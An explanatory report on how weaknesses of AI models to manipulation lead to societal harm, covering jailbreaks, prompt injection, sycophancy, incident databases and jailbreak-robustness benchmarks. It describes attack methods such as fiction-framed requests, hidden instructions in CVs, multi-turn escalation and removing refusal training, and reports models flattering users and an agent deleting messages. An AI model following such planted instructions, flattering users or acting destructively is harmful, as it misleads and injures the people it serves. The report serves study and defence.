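# How Weaknesses of AI Models to Manipulation Lead to Harm in Society

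## How AI models can be manipulated and can manipulate people

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and the newer ones also handle images and speech, search the web and operate other software. People can manipulate these models. A user may persuade a chatbot to give help that its maker meant it to refuse, or an outsider may plant instructions in a web page that the chatbot will read. The models can also manipulate people by flattering, deceiving or persuading them. Some harms require both kinds of manipulation, while others require neither because the model would have given the same help to anyone who asked.

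### The layers of a deployed system

The public almost always uses AI models through deployed systems. A deployed system is a model together with its instructions, filters, tools and account monitoring. A safeguard is anything meant to stop harmful use of that system, such as the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, a filter, an age check or an account ban.

Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, much of it from books and the internet, and then fine-tune it on a far smaller set of examples so that it behaves like an assistant. Neither step removes the model's ability to do harm. A model that can write emails can also write fraudulent ones, and by default it will try to do what the user asks, as the security engineer Rescorla explains in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026). Developers therefore add refusal training, which is further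 fine-tuning to decline certain requests. This gives the model a tendency to refuse, stored in the same numerical weights as everything else it has learned, rather than a rule that a separate program enforces.

Filters are separate programs. Most are smaller AI models, called classifiers, that check requests and answers. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page from Claude's maker, Anthropic, describes one such system. Classifiers check every request, along with any files and search results the model reads. If a classifier flags a request for attack software, a less capable model answers instead and the user sees a notice. The filters also flag a good deal of legitimate work, so Anthropic currently advises professional biologists not to use Fable models for research.

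Many businesses build products on another company's model. These businesses, called operators, write instructions that the model receives before the conversation. OpenAI trains its models to put its own system-level rules first, then the operator's instructions, then the user's, and last anything that arrives through a tool. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a maths tutor that the operator has told to help without giving away the answer. When the pupil begs for the answer, a model that ranks the two instructions correctly starts factoring the equation with the pupil.

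A model becomes an agent when it is given tools, such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. The model still only produces text, but a program detects tool requests written in a special format, runs the tools and returns the results to the model, repeating this until the job is done. A bad output then leads to a bad action, and the user may see none of the steps in between. Rescorla mentions an agent that began deleting all the messages of a Meta employee who worked on AI safety.

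Account monitoring tracks behaviour over time because some misuse is invisible in any single message. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that summarises many interactions to spot misuse such as an automated propaganda operation. The company can then warn the account holder or close the account. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company makes its model refuse more often for accounts it judges to be high-risk. Operators have to do some of this themselves, and Anthropic suggests giving each user an ID so that operators can trace misuse to a person.

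Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads such an open-weight model can run it without the filters or monitoring. The model still has its refusal training, but Rescorla reports that users can reverse this training fairly easily, with little loss of the model's ability.

### Why a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

Older technology had this problem too, and engineers mostly fixed it. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) gives the example of the telephone network, which once carried voices and control commands on the same line, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Phone companies ended this in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel. Attackers similarly typed database commands into web forms, until programmers adopted a way of submitting queries that prevents the database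 from treating a visitor's text as a command.

A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and any web page it fetches as one stream of text. Labels mark where each part begins, but the model has to learn what the labels mean, and nothing forces it to act on them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, states that there are no instructions or data inside the model, only ever the "next token". Experiments in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) support this, showing that models identify the speaker more by how a passage sounds than by its label.

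Training can help models resist manipulation. After OpenAI trained a small model to prioritize instructions by rank, its score on one internal test of conflicts between system rules and users rose from 0.84 to 0.95. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as much harder to subvert through planted instructions than the previous model. But this resistance is still a learned habit, not a hard security boundary. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about labels and written warnings, though it considers them good engineering practice.

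Could better training ever close the gap completely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it could not, as long as trusted and untrusted text pass through the same machinery. Suppose you had to tell, from the model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether the text came from a trusted source, with even odds beforehand. The lowest error rate anyone could achieve is

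½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two populations of representations are. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all, so the error reaches zero only when there is no overlap. At the model's input there is always some, because words like "you" and "write" turn up in orders and in documents alike and get the same representation in both. Deeper in the model, where context has altered each representation, the overlap is something Pant and colleagues assume, though they can point to attacks that work. They add that a finite amount of training cannot cover the unlimited number of ways to encode the same content.

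The result shows that no defense inside the model can guarantee perfect protection. It does not estimate how often real attacks succeed, and it does not apply to designs that make the decision outside the model, such as those where a separate program decides whether the agent may send an email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that even with a perfect boundary, an agent that follows no planted instructions can still act on planted falsehoods, such as a wrong account number. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as writing that the problem of planted instructions, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

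### Four forms of manipulation

A *jailbreak* is user input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to refuse. For example, if a chatbot refuses to write an email that tricks people out of their card details, a user might ask for the same email as a scene in a novel. Such disguises can work because generative AI cannot easily tell a harmless request from a malicious one, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from the US Congress's audit office. Systems also refuse innocent requests, and Rescorla notes that users respond by rephrasing or pleading that they will lose their job. The same tactics sometimes get past justified refusals.

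In a *prompt injection*, a third party places instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them against its user's interest. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. Rescorla cites a 2025 count of 18 scientific preprints with hidden instructions, some demanding a positive review, evidently meant for referees who use a chatbot to read papers. (Some authors also use the term for users who override an operator's instructions, but OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves it for attacks by third parties.) A bare command in the middle of a page works less well than it used to. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes newer attacks that read like a plausible office email, which filters usually miss because detecting them is much like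 detecting a lie.

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with and affirm its user at the expense of truth or the user's good. For example, a man asks a chatbot whether he was right to stop speaking to his sister after a quarrel, and it assures him that he was. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In experiments with a total of 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship. This harm can occur without anyone attacking the model. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that turned out to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company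 began withdrawing it three days later (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

*Persuasive output* is text, voice or images from a model that change what a person believes or does. Much of it is harmless, and some does good. But someone could generate a realistic picture of a flooded high street and post it as news, which would keep people from driving into town. Nothing in the request would give a filter reason to block it. Rescorla argues that disinformation in general is objectionable because someone passes the content off as true, which happens after the model has generated it.

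### How the two directions combine

The email in the novel does harm only when the person who asked for it sends it out under a ticket seller's name and a concert-goer types in a card number. The victim may never have used a chatbot. The jailbreak and the deception are separate steps, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. GAO cites an academic study in which generative AI cut the cost of phishing (fraud by fake message) by more than 95%. That saving comes from using a model at all, so a fraudster who got the same email without a jailbreak would save just as much.

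A prompt injection can also deceive the model's own user. For example, a recruiter might read a hijacked model's glowing assessment and invite the wrong candidate. Rescorla observes that limits on tools can stop a hijacked agent from mailing out private files, but can't stop it from writing a favourable review.

Sycophancy can also weaken a model's safeguards. GAO describes attackers who work toward a forbidden request in small, innocent-looking steps, relying on the system's tendency to comply. A distressed person in a long conversation might well take similar steps without intending to bypass a safeguard, and in that case it is hard to distinguish sycophancy from a jailbreak.

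### Bypassed, too weak, or never there

Harmful output from an AI model often occurs without anyone breaking through a safeguard. What would have prevented the harm depends on whether someone did.

When a user has bypassed a working safeguard, the company that runs the system is the one that can respond, with better refusal training, better filters and quicker detection of the account. How much these measures would have helped depends on what other resources the user had. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks takes this into account, using Log4Shell, a serious software flaw from 2021, as an example. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone knew of it would rate as severe, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

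Limiting what an agent may do, or having it ask before it acts, helps against prompt injection. Closing the user's account would not help, because the user is the victim.

*Plain compliance* is harmful help given on an ordinary request, with no safeguard bypassed. Rescorla's example is the image generator Grok, which did not effectively restrict explicit imagery when its owners built it into the social network X. Users turned other people's ordinary photographs into explicit images on a large scale. Research into jailbreaks would not have helped the people in those photographs, but an ordinary filter might have helped a lot. Software that detects nudity already exists, and Rescorla thinks companies could probably use it to block most explicit output. Blocking only the images whose subjects have not consented is much harder, because a picture does not show consent. For the flooded high street,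 there may be no filter to build, which would leave prevention to the platforms where people post such things.

Other tools have no safeguards at all, because someone built them for a harmful purpose or removed the safeguards. An open-weight model with its refusals removed is such a tool for nearly all its users, since one person undid the training and the rest downloaded the result. Improving ChatGPT or Claude does not affect these tools, but pressure on websites, app stores and social networks can to some extent. The site Mr. Deepfakes, which specialised in sexual images of people who had not agreed to them, shut down after press coverage and a new US law, but Rescorla cites research suggesting that the activity moved to other sites and did not shrink.

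Someone refused by a hosted chatbot can also turn to an open-weight model that is somewhat less capable and needs its own hardware. Fixing a jailbreak in the chatbot therefore deprives a determined and well-funded attacker of roughly the extra capability and convenience that the chatbot has over the open-weight model. A refusal may still be enough to deter a person who is acting on impulse.

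## The steps between a weakness and a harm, and how each is measured

A fraudulent email written by a jailbroken chatbot causes no financial loss until someone sends it and a victim falls for it. Even then, the fraudster might have taken the same money with an email written by hand. Most studies measure only one of the steps from the first attempt to the loss, and a large number at one step can accompany very little harm at the end.

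### A formula for extra harm

Extra harm is the harm that would not have happened without the model's help. For a jailbreak, it is the product of six factors:

extra harm = N × s × u × a × h × (1 − c)

- N is the number of people who try to get harmful help.
- s is the share of them who get past the safeguards at least once.
- u is the share of those people who receive usable output, meaning output accurate and complete enough to help them do harm.
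- a is the share of people with usable output who act on it.
- h is the average number of victims for each person who acts.
- c is the share of this harm that would have happened anyway, because the person would have managed with a search engine, another model or no help at all.

Each share refers only to the people who reached the previous step, so combining numbers from different studies is risky. People who jailbreak a chatbot out of curiosity are far less likely to act on the answer than people who already have a target, so a value of *a* measured in one group would be wrong for the other.

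The value of s depends on how often people try. If each try has the same chance p of working, independently of the others, and everyone tries k times, then

s = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

because (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that every try fails.

In an invented example, a thousand people each try 20 times to manipulate a model, and each try has a 5% chance of working. The chance that all 20 tries fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so about 640 people succeed at least once. Half of them get usable help, and a tenth of those, or 32 people, act on it. If each of the 32 harms one person and 60% of that harm would have happened anyway, the result is about 13 extra victims.

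If the developer improves the refusal training and halves the chance of success per try to 2.5%, the number of extra victims falls to about 8, whereas halving the harm would leave 6 or 7. Successful tries fall by half, from 1,000 to 500, but a person needs only one success, and at 5% many people had several. Someone who would have got through three times and now gets through once still has the help. The share of people who get through therefore falls only from 64% to 40%. To halve the harm, the developer would have to bring the chance per try down to about 1.9%. Among people willing to try 100 times, going from 5% to 2.5% reduces the share who get through only from 99% to 92%.

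Limiting the number of tries can work better. If account monitoring stopped everyone after five tries, each with the original 5% chance of success, only 23% would get through, leaving four or five extra victims. (This assumes that nobody opens a second account.) With no safeguards, all 1,000 people would get through, and there would be 20 extra victims. So the original safeguard, which blocks 95% of tries, prevents only 7 of those 20. A real safeguard would also discourage some people from trying, which lowers N.

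Real tries are not independent, and this can greatly change the amount of harm. If 5% of the people know a wording that always works and the rest never find one, the average success rate per try is still 5%, but only 50 people get through, and the extra harm drops from 13 victims to one. A published success rate per try fits either situation, so to tell them apart you need to know how successes cluster among people.

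With plain compliance, there is nothing to get past, so s is 1. For prompt injection, N would be the number of times an agent reads planted instructions, and the agent, rather than a person, takes the harmful action. For sycophancy, N is the number of people the model flatters, and the person who acts on the bad advice may also be the victim.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

The factor c is the hardest to measure, because nobody can watch the same person act once with the model and once without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) made this comparison central to the debate about whether companies should publish model weights. It proposed judging open-weight models by their *marginal risk*, the risk of misuse they add beyond what closed models or older technology such as web search already pose. For one person, the corresponding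 measure is *uplift*, which is how much more harm that person can do with the model than with the other means available to them.

Their framework has six steps. The analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The second and third steps are to describe how much of the threatened harm occurs without open models and what already defends against it. For phishing, the existing defenses include email filters, which can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it. The fourth step is to look for evidence that open models add to the harm. The last two are to consider how easily new defenses could counter the added harm and to state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

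Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that none of the six was enough on its own to show an increase in risk, though they did not conclude that the six were wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could run the same tools first, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that a malicious user had succeeded with an open model. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People were already making such images, and by 2020 a single bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But users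 could fine-tune an open model on one particular person, non-experts could then run it on a laptop, and nobody could recall the copies.

A model's marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline, so a claim about it is hard to interpret unless the baseline is given. Suppose an open-weight model and a jailbroken chatbot both give the same harmful help. Each adds nothing when measured against the other, so each company can truthfully report a low marginal risk, even if the two products together have made the harm much easier than it was before either existed.

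Baselines also go out of date. When Kapoor and colleagues made their judgment about software flaws, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not greatly shift the balance between attack and defense. Attackers have since taken up AI on a large scale. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public dataset, lists 289 reported cyberattacks from January 2023 to November 17, 2026 in which someone stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. Five date from 2023, 27 from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026. In every listed case from 2024, the AI only assisted a human, but in 79 of the 2026 cases it reportedly did attack work itself.

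These figures do not directly refute the 2024 judgment, which concerned one task and one type of model, because the dataset covers whole attacks and many of the models in it are unnamed. But attackers have now been seen using AI, so a lack of observed use is no longer a reason to think the risk is low.

### Six ways that recorded harm comes about

Incident studies start with a harm that has already happened and trace it back. Hoffmann (2025) did this in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* for incidents in the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit catalogue of harms and near misses launched in November 2020. Hoffmann works at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security.

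Hoffmann's main concept is the "chain of harm", the series of events that leads from the deployment of an AI system to the harmful outcome. An event counts as AI harm only if the harm is directly linked to what the system did. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms from repeated patterns in these chains.

| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds a system for a harmful purpose | Apps that turn ordinary photographs of women into fake nudes |
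| AI misuse | A user does harm with a system, against the developer's intentions | Users of the forum 4chan made cloned celebrity voices utter hateful messages |
| Attack on an AI system | An attacker exploits a flaw in the system | Users got round ChatGPT's safeguards soon after its release |
| AI failure | The system makes an error or produces biased output | An Arkansas algorithm miscalculated home-care hours for over 19% of people in a care programme |
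| Failure of human oversight | People who should catch a system's errors do not | Voice software flagged 97% of recordings of an English test as suspicious, and reviewers still declared over half of those invalid |
| Integration harm | A system works as intended but does damage in its setting | Starbucks scheduling software gave workers unpredictable hours and pay |

The mechanisms can overlap. For example, a person who jailbreaks a chatbot to write malware is attacking the system to misuse it. Sycophancy has no category of its own and could count as an AI failure or an integration harm, depending on whether the developer regards the flattery as a malfunction.

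Hoffmann first derived the six mechanisms from more than 200 incidents that CSET had annotated in earlier work. Those incidents were not chosen at random, and the database had since grown by over 50%, so Hoffmann then sorted a random sample of 200 incidents to check that the mechanisms still fitted. AI failure was the most common, with 89 incidents. In another 48, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built one for the purpose, because outsiders usually cannot see which model a product runs on. The validation shows that the categories cover the cases, but not whether a second person would have sorted them the same way.

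Most of the attacks on AI systems in the database were experiments that harmed nobody. Security researchers found flaws in GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, that could leak a programmer's data, and others showed that they could make a Tesla on autopilot veer toward oncoming traffic. Hoffmann found that people who attacked systems outside experiments often wanted to get around a generative model's safeguards.

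Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities, based on cases rather than a calculated correlation. Many of the harmful systems, like the Arkansas algorithm, did one narrow job and were primitive compared with a modern chatbot. These cases are convincing evidence about AI harm in general, because a crude scoring program can affect thousands of people if an agency relies on it, but they are much weaker evidence about manipulation. The rise since 2024 in cyberattacks that AI partly carries out would be hard to explain if capability did not matter there.

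An earlier survey, *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), had found even fewer real attacks. Researchers at Google DeepMind and other parts of Google collected 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. In nearly nine out of ten, people had used features available to everyone, for instance to clone a voice or generate a fake photograph. The most common goal was to influence public opinion (27% of cases), followed by making money from products and services (21%) and fraud (18%). Attacks on the AI systems themselves were almost all research demonstrations. The survey found only two real-world attacks, neither of which involved a criminal jailbreaking a mainstream chatbot: a tool that lets artists alter their pictures to spoil any model trained on them, and a chatbot with its restrictions removed.

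The true number was probably higher, as Marchal and colleagues acknowledge, because jailbreaks often get no publicity. A journalist who comes across a fake nude usually can't tell whether its maker had to get past a model's refusal. The survey's definition of misuse also excluded malfunctions that nobody caused deliberately, so the survey could not have included most harm from sycophancy.

By 2026, reported incidents included attacks on systems in use. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, a quarterly post on the database's blog, lists a case in which a message in Morse code reportedly induced a trading bot linked to Grok to transfer $200,000 in tokens. The figure of two is therefore out of date. The survey's wider finding, that most reported misuse requires no attack, fits the newer reports better. Atherton's largest groups for May to July 2026 are scams and impersonation, with 27 entries,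 and political influence, with 25. Agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse together have 11. But these lists also come mostly from reporting by outsiders, who would often miss a jailbreak.

### Four grades of evidence

Evidence about how a weakness leads to harm varies widely in how many of the steps it covers, so it helps to sort the evidence into four grades.

A *tested weakness* is one for which testers got the harmful output but nobody came to harm. In one investigation recorded in the database, testers got ChatGPT to reveal parts of its training data, including people's phone numbers and addresses. Such a test gives an estimate of p, the chance per try, and also of u if someone checks whether the output is any good.

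*Observed misuse* means that someone saw real actors using a model for harm, but the result is unknown or was prevented. For example, Hoffmann cites a report by Microsoft and OpenAI that hackers working for four governments had used ChatGPT for phishing. This shows that N is not zero and that at least some people got something they wanted. It doesn't show whether any of the messages fooled anyone.

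*Traced harm* requires an identified victim and records that show what the model contributed. Marchal and colleagues include the case of a finance worker who transferred $25 million after a video call on which scammers used generative AI to impersonate several colleagues. Every step in this case has been traced except c. Fraudsters stole from companies long before they could fake a video call, and one case cannot show whether this fraud would have succeeded without the fakes.

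A *measured effect* is one found by comparison with people or cases without the model. Hoffmann describes one for ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, which the Chicago police introduced in 2016. A 2024 evaluation compared the six years after its introduction with the period before. The system led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice the earlier level. Officers then reached emergency calls more slowly and were less likely to arrest the perpetrator. Nobody manipulated ShotSpotter, but a study of a jailbreak would need similar before-and-after figures, or a control group, to reach this grade.

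The grades rank how well researchers have documented a harm, not how bad it is. A slight change in people's opinions can reach the highest grade because researchers can randomly assign thousands of volunteers to talk to a chatbot or not. A death may never get beyond traced harm, since nobody can observe what would have happened to the person without the conversation, but it would be a mistake to dismiss the death for that reason.

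*AI Hacking Incidents* classes 146 of its 289 attacks as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected. "Confirmed" means there is good evidence that the attackers used AI, not that the attack succeeded or would have failed without AI.

### Incident databases and their counts

The AI Incident Database is growing faster than it used to. It passed 1,200 incidents in 2025, and TechRound, citing a count by the news site Cybernews, reported 346 incidents for that year, with deepfakes the largest group. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) covers 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025. The next quarter added 108, according to Atherton's roundup of February 2026, and the quarter after that added 109, judging by the numbering on either side of Atherton's roundup of May 2026. The database added 148 from May to July 2026 and another 210 in the following three and a half months, reaching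 Incident 1828 by mid-November.

The count depends on which incidents editors find and add as well as on what happens, so the increase does not by itself show that harm doubled within a year. Atherton warns that clusters in the database partly reflect what someone chose to research. The entries for May to July include a large group from Kosovo because Atherton saw reports of fake election videos there, then searched the local press and worked backward in time. Incidents are numbered by when an editor added them, not by when they happened, and the same batch contains a wrongful arrest from 2021 and a failure of earthquake alerts in 2023.

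Each entry counts once, though the amount of harm also varies enormously between entries. One describes a Taiwanese romance-scam ring that allegedly used voice-changing software and defrauded more than 20,000 people. Another describes a self-driving bus in Japan that hit a stone wall without injuring anyone. Many entries, like the one about the bus, involve neither manipulation of an AI nor manipulation by one, so the total is not a count of the harms that jailbreaks, prompt injections or flattering chatbots cause.

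MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* tries to account for the size of each harm. A language model reads the reports on each incident and rates its severity on five levels in each of 13 categories, such as financial loss or psychological harm. According to MIT, the model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as closely as two experts agree with each other. MIT also describes the sample of incidents as subject to bias because people submit reports voluntarily, and better ratings cannot correct that bias.

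Much of that bias comes from the press. Hoffmann points out that the database depends on journalists, who favour incidents that grab attention or fit a current debate. Deliberate misuse of generative AI does both, so databases probably overrepresent it compared with less newsworthy harms from poorly deployed software. Some harms hardly appear at all because they don't happen on a particular day. Hoffmann's examples include the effect of AI companions on people's relationships. This is a serious gap for sycophancy, because a year of bad advice can slowly isolate someone without producing an event for a newspaper to report.

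The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news articles automatically. In early December 2026 it held about 19,565 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database, largely because it covers a wider range of events. Hazards are events that could have led to harm, and one of the newest entries was a company's lawsuit over the data used to train ChatGPT. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more media attention. Neither trend measures harm per use, the rate that would matter most, because neither database records how often people use AI without incident.

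### What companies can see

A company that runs a model can see users' requests, which reporters cannot. It can check whether a person was refused and then succeeded by rephrasing, or got help on the first request. That makes company threat reports the best public source on the early steps from weakness to harm. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company's investigators find suspicious activity through detection software, the enforcement team, outside partners and public sources. They then work out what the person was doing and, where they can, who it was, before closing the accounts.

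AI companies choose which cases of misuse reach the public. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from espionage to networks of fake dating apps. The company says these cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Such a collection might omit a routine fraud that ten thousand people attempt, but would include a single inventive case of espionage. Readers therefore cannot use it to work out what share of misuse is espionage, or how often jailbreaks succeed.

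Anyone selecting cases can choose only from those that were detected, so the people who hid best are missing. Activity elsewhere is also missing, because Anthropic sees only the use of its own models. If a criminal planned an attack with Claude and wrote the malware with an open-weight model, Anthropic would have direct evidence only of the planning. After Anthropic closes an account, it rarely knows what the person does next, such as giving up or switching to another chatbot. That information bears on c in the formula.

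The absence of reported cases calls for the same caution. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's output, Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, in the operations it reports. Strong safeguards could explain this, as Anthropic suggests. But attackers might also have used cheaper models that already met their needs, or misused Fable and Mythos without being detected.

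Anthropic tries to estimate uplift, which it defines as how much more harm AI caused compared with no AI, judged by speed, scale and depth. This usefully supplements counting victims, because a model may let the same criminal do the same thing faster or to more people. But the estimates are investigators' judgments. When investigators write that some of the campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier, they are relying on experience with similar attacks, not a comparison with a matched group of attackers who lacked AI. By the four grades, such a case can count as traced harm if it has a known victim, but not as a measured effect. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that it catches attackers. The logs are still valuable, but claims about what someone typed into Claude deserve more confidence than claims about what would have happened without AI.

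### Court complaints, tests and experiments

Lawsuits can reveal private conversations that no company would publish. A complaint may quote months of a person's exchanges with a chatbot, alongside the dates of what the person did. But the plaintiff's lawyers choose the passages that support their client, and they have to allege that the chatbot caused the harm in order to have a case. A settlement often ends the matter before a court examines the full record. The cases that reach court are also unusual, because somebody has to discover the conversations and be willing and able to sue. A complaint on its own is therefore much better evidence that a conversation took place than that it caused the harm.

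Red-team tests, in which people play the attacker to find flaws, have the opposite strengths. Testers control the conditions and can repeat them, so they can directly measure the chance that an attack succeeds on each try. But they may be far more skilled than ordinary users, or give up sooner than a determined criminal, and they often test a model without the filters and account monitoring used in its public version. Researchers also tend to publish the attacks that worked. According to Hoffmann, an assessment of misuse has to establish whether a model can do the malicious task and how well it does it compared with existing methods. Counting how often a model fails to refuse establishes neither, because a model may agree to help and then produce code that doesn't run.

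Researchers can estimate what a model adds by randomly giving some volunteers the model and others a search engine, then comparing the two groups. They cannot ethically or legally let participants carry out a serious crime, so for the gravest harms these experiments stop at an intermediate step, such as finding information. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which access to a language model did not significantly increase people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. Those models are now far behind the best ones, so these results don't establish what current models add. Kapoor and colleagues also doubted that information was the main obstacle to such an attack. If they were right, even if a newer experiment found a large increase in access to information, the resulting increase in attacks might be small.

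## When a refused request becomes usable help

A jailbreak adds little harm if the answer is wrong, or if the user could have bought the same help elsewhere for $13 a month. How often a model fails to refuse is therefore only a starting point for estimating harm.

### Why refusal training fails

Refusal training uses far fewer examples than the training that gives a model its skills, so the model can handle many kinds of request that it never learned to refuse. A harmful request in an unusual form may be one of them. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits this explanation, called mismatched generalisation, to a 2023 paper by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt. Wei and colleagues' second explanation is that a user can word a request so that the model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse.

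Better training would still not reveal why a user wants an answer, since a chemist and a poisoner can type the same question. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, ran into this problem while writing test questions for FAR.AI, a California nonprofit that looks for flaws in AI systems. They wanted technical requests that would be harmful whoever made them, and had two specialists rate each one. The specialists partly disagreed about chemistry and explosives, where the same materials and procedures have ordinary industrial uses. A model has to make that judgment with little information beyond what the user tells it. *Safety and Security Analysis of Large Language Models* (Akiri, Simpson and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models and found that some stopped refusing a request once the user merely claimed a harmless purpose.

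Refusal training also works on one conversation at a time, so it can miss a harmful project that someone spreads over several weeks of innocent-looking questions. Account monitoring may connect those conversations if they all happen at one company, but nobody can connect them if the person uses three companies' chatbots. Persistence can also work within a single conversation. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) found that multi-turn attacks sometimes succeeded against every leading model it tested, including about 8% of those against the most resistant, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

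### How hard the models are to break

The UK government's AI Security Institute employs people to attack leading models and find universal jailbreaks, which are reusable methods of getting help with a whole category of harmful tasks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Davies (2025) used the time an attack took as a rough measure of robustness. The testers had broken every model they tried, but the time varied. One model took about 10 minutes with a public attack they already knew, and another, released six months later, took over seven hours.

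Seven hours is a great improvement, but somebody has to find the universal jailbreak only once. The formula for extra harm gave very different results for independent tries and for a wording that always works, and a universal jailbreak is close to the second case. The added difficulty protects the public from people who must find an attack themselves, but much less from people who can copy or buy one, at least until the company notices the attack and blocks it.

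The improvement is also uneven. Davies described a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Breaking the latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours. In data from a public attack competition, a model's capability, as measured by a science benchmark, explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies attributes most of the progress to companies' deliberate investment, for example in separate classifiers.

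For FAR.AI's comparison in the summer of 2026, Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, largely from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. The team used the attacks to try to get answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

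Timm and colleagues first tested each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tested it on 24 others, and if it passed again, on the full 72. They called an attack universal if it then succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
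|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Expertise made attacks on the weaker models much more effective. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with about 6% of the random ones. The dollar figures assume random search by an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

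The technical report doesn't support FAR.AI's claim, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 was enough for an attack that worked across every domain. A jailbreak counted if it was universal in just one domain, and none of the expert's attacks was universal for biology on Grok 4.5, compared with ten on Grok 4.3. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did the same as Grok 4.3 or worse. This fits Davies's observation that companies protect some subjects far more than others.

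The zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI don't rule out successful attacks. If 1,000 random tries all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so a few hundred thousand could still work. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which cost more but can be particularly effective against well-defended models. By early August someone had found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. The ranking is probably sound for the models of that summer, since the gap is so large. But "over $14,000" is a lower limit on the cost of one search method, and companies have released newer models since.

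### Why a success rate is not a harm rate

FAR.AI's success rates depend on three automated graders. One judged how fully each answer complied, another its relevance, and the third how much of the expected harmful content it contained. Timm and colleagues checked the graders against human judgments of 600 answers. The graders wrongly passed 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so the true number of jailbreaks is probably higher than the table shows.

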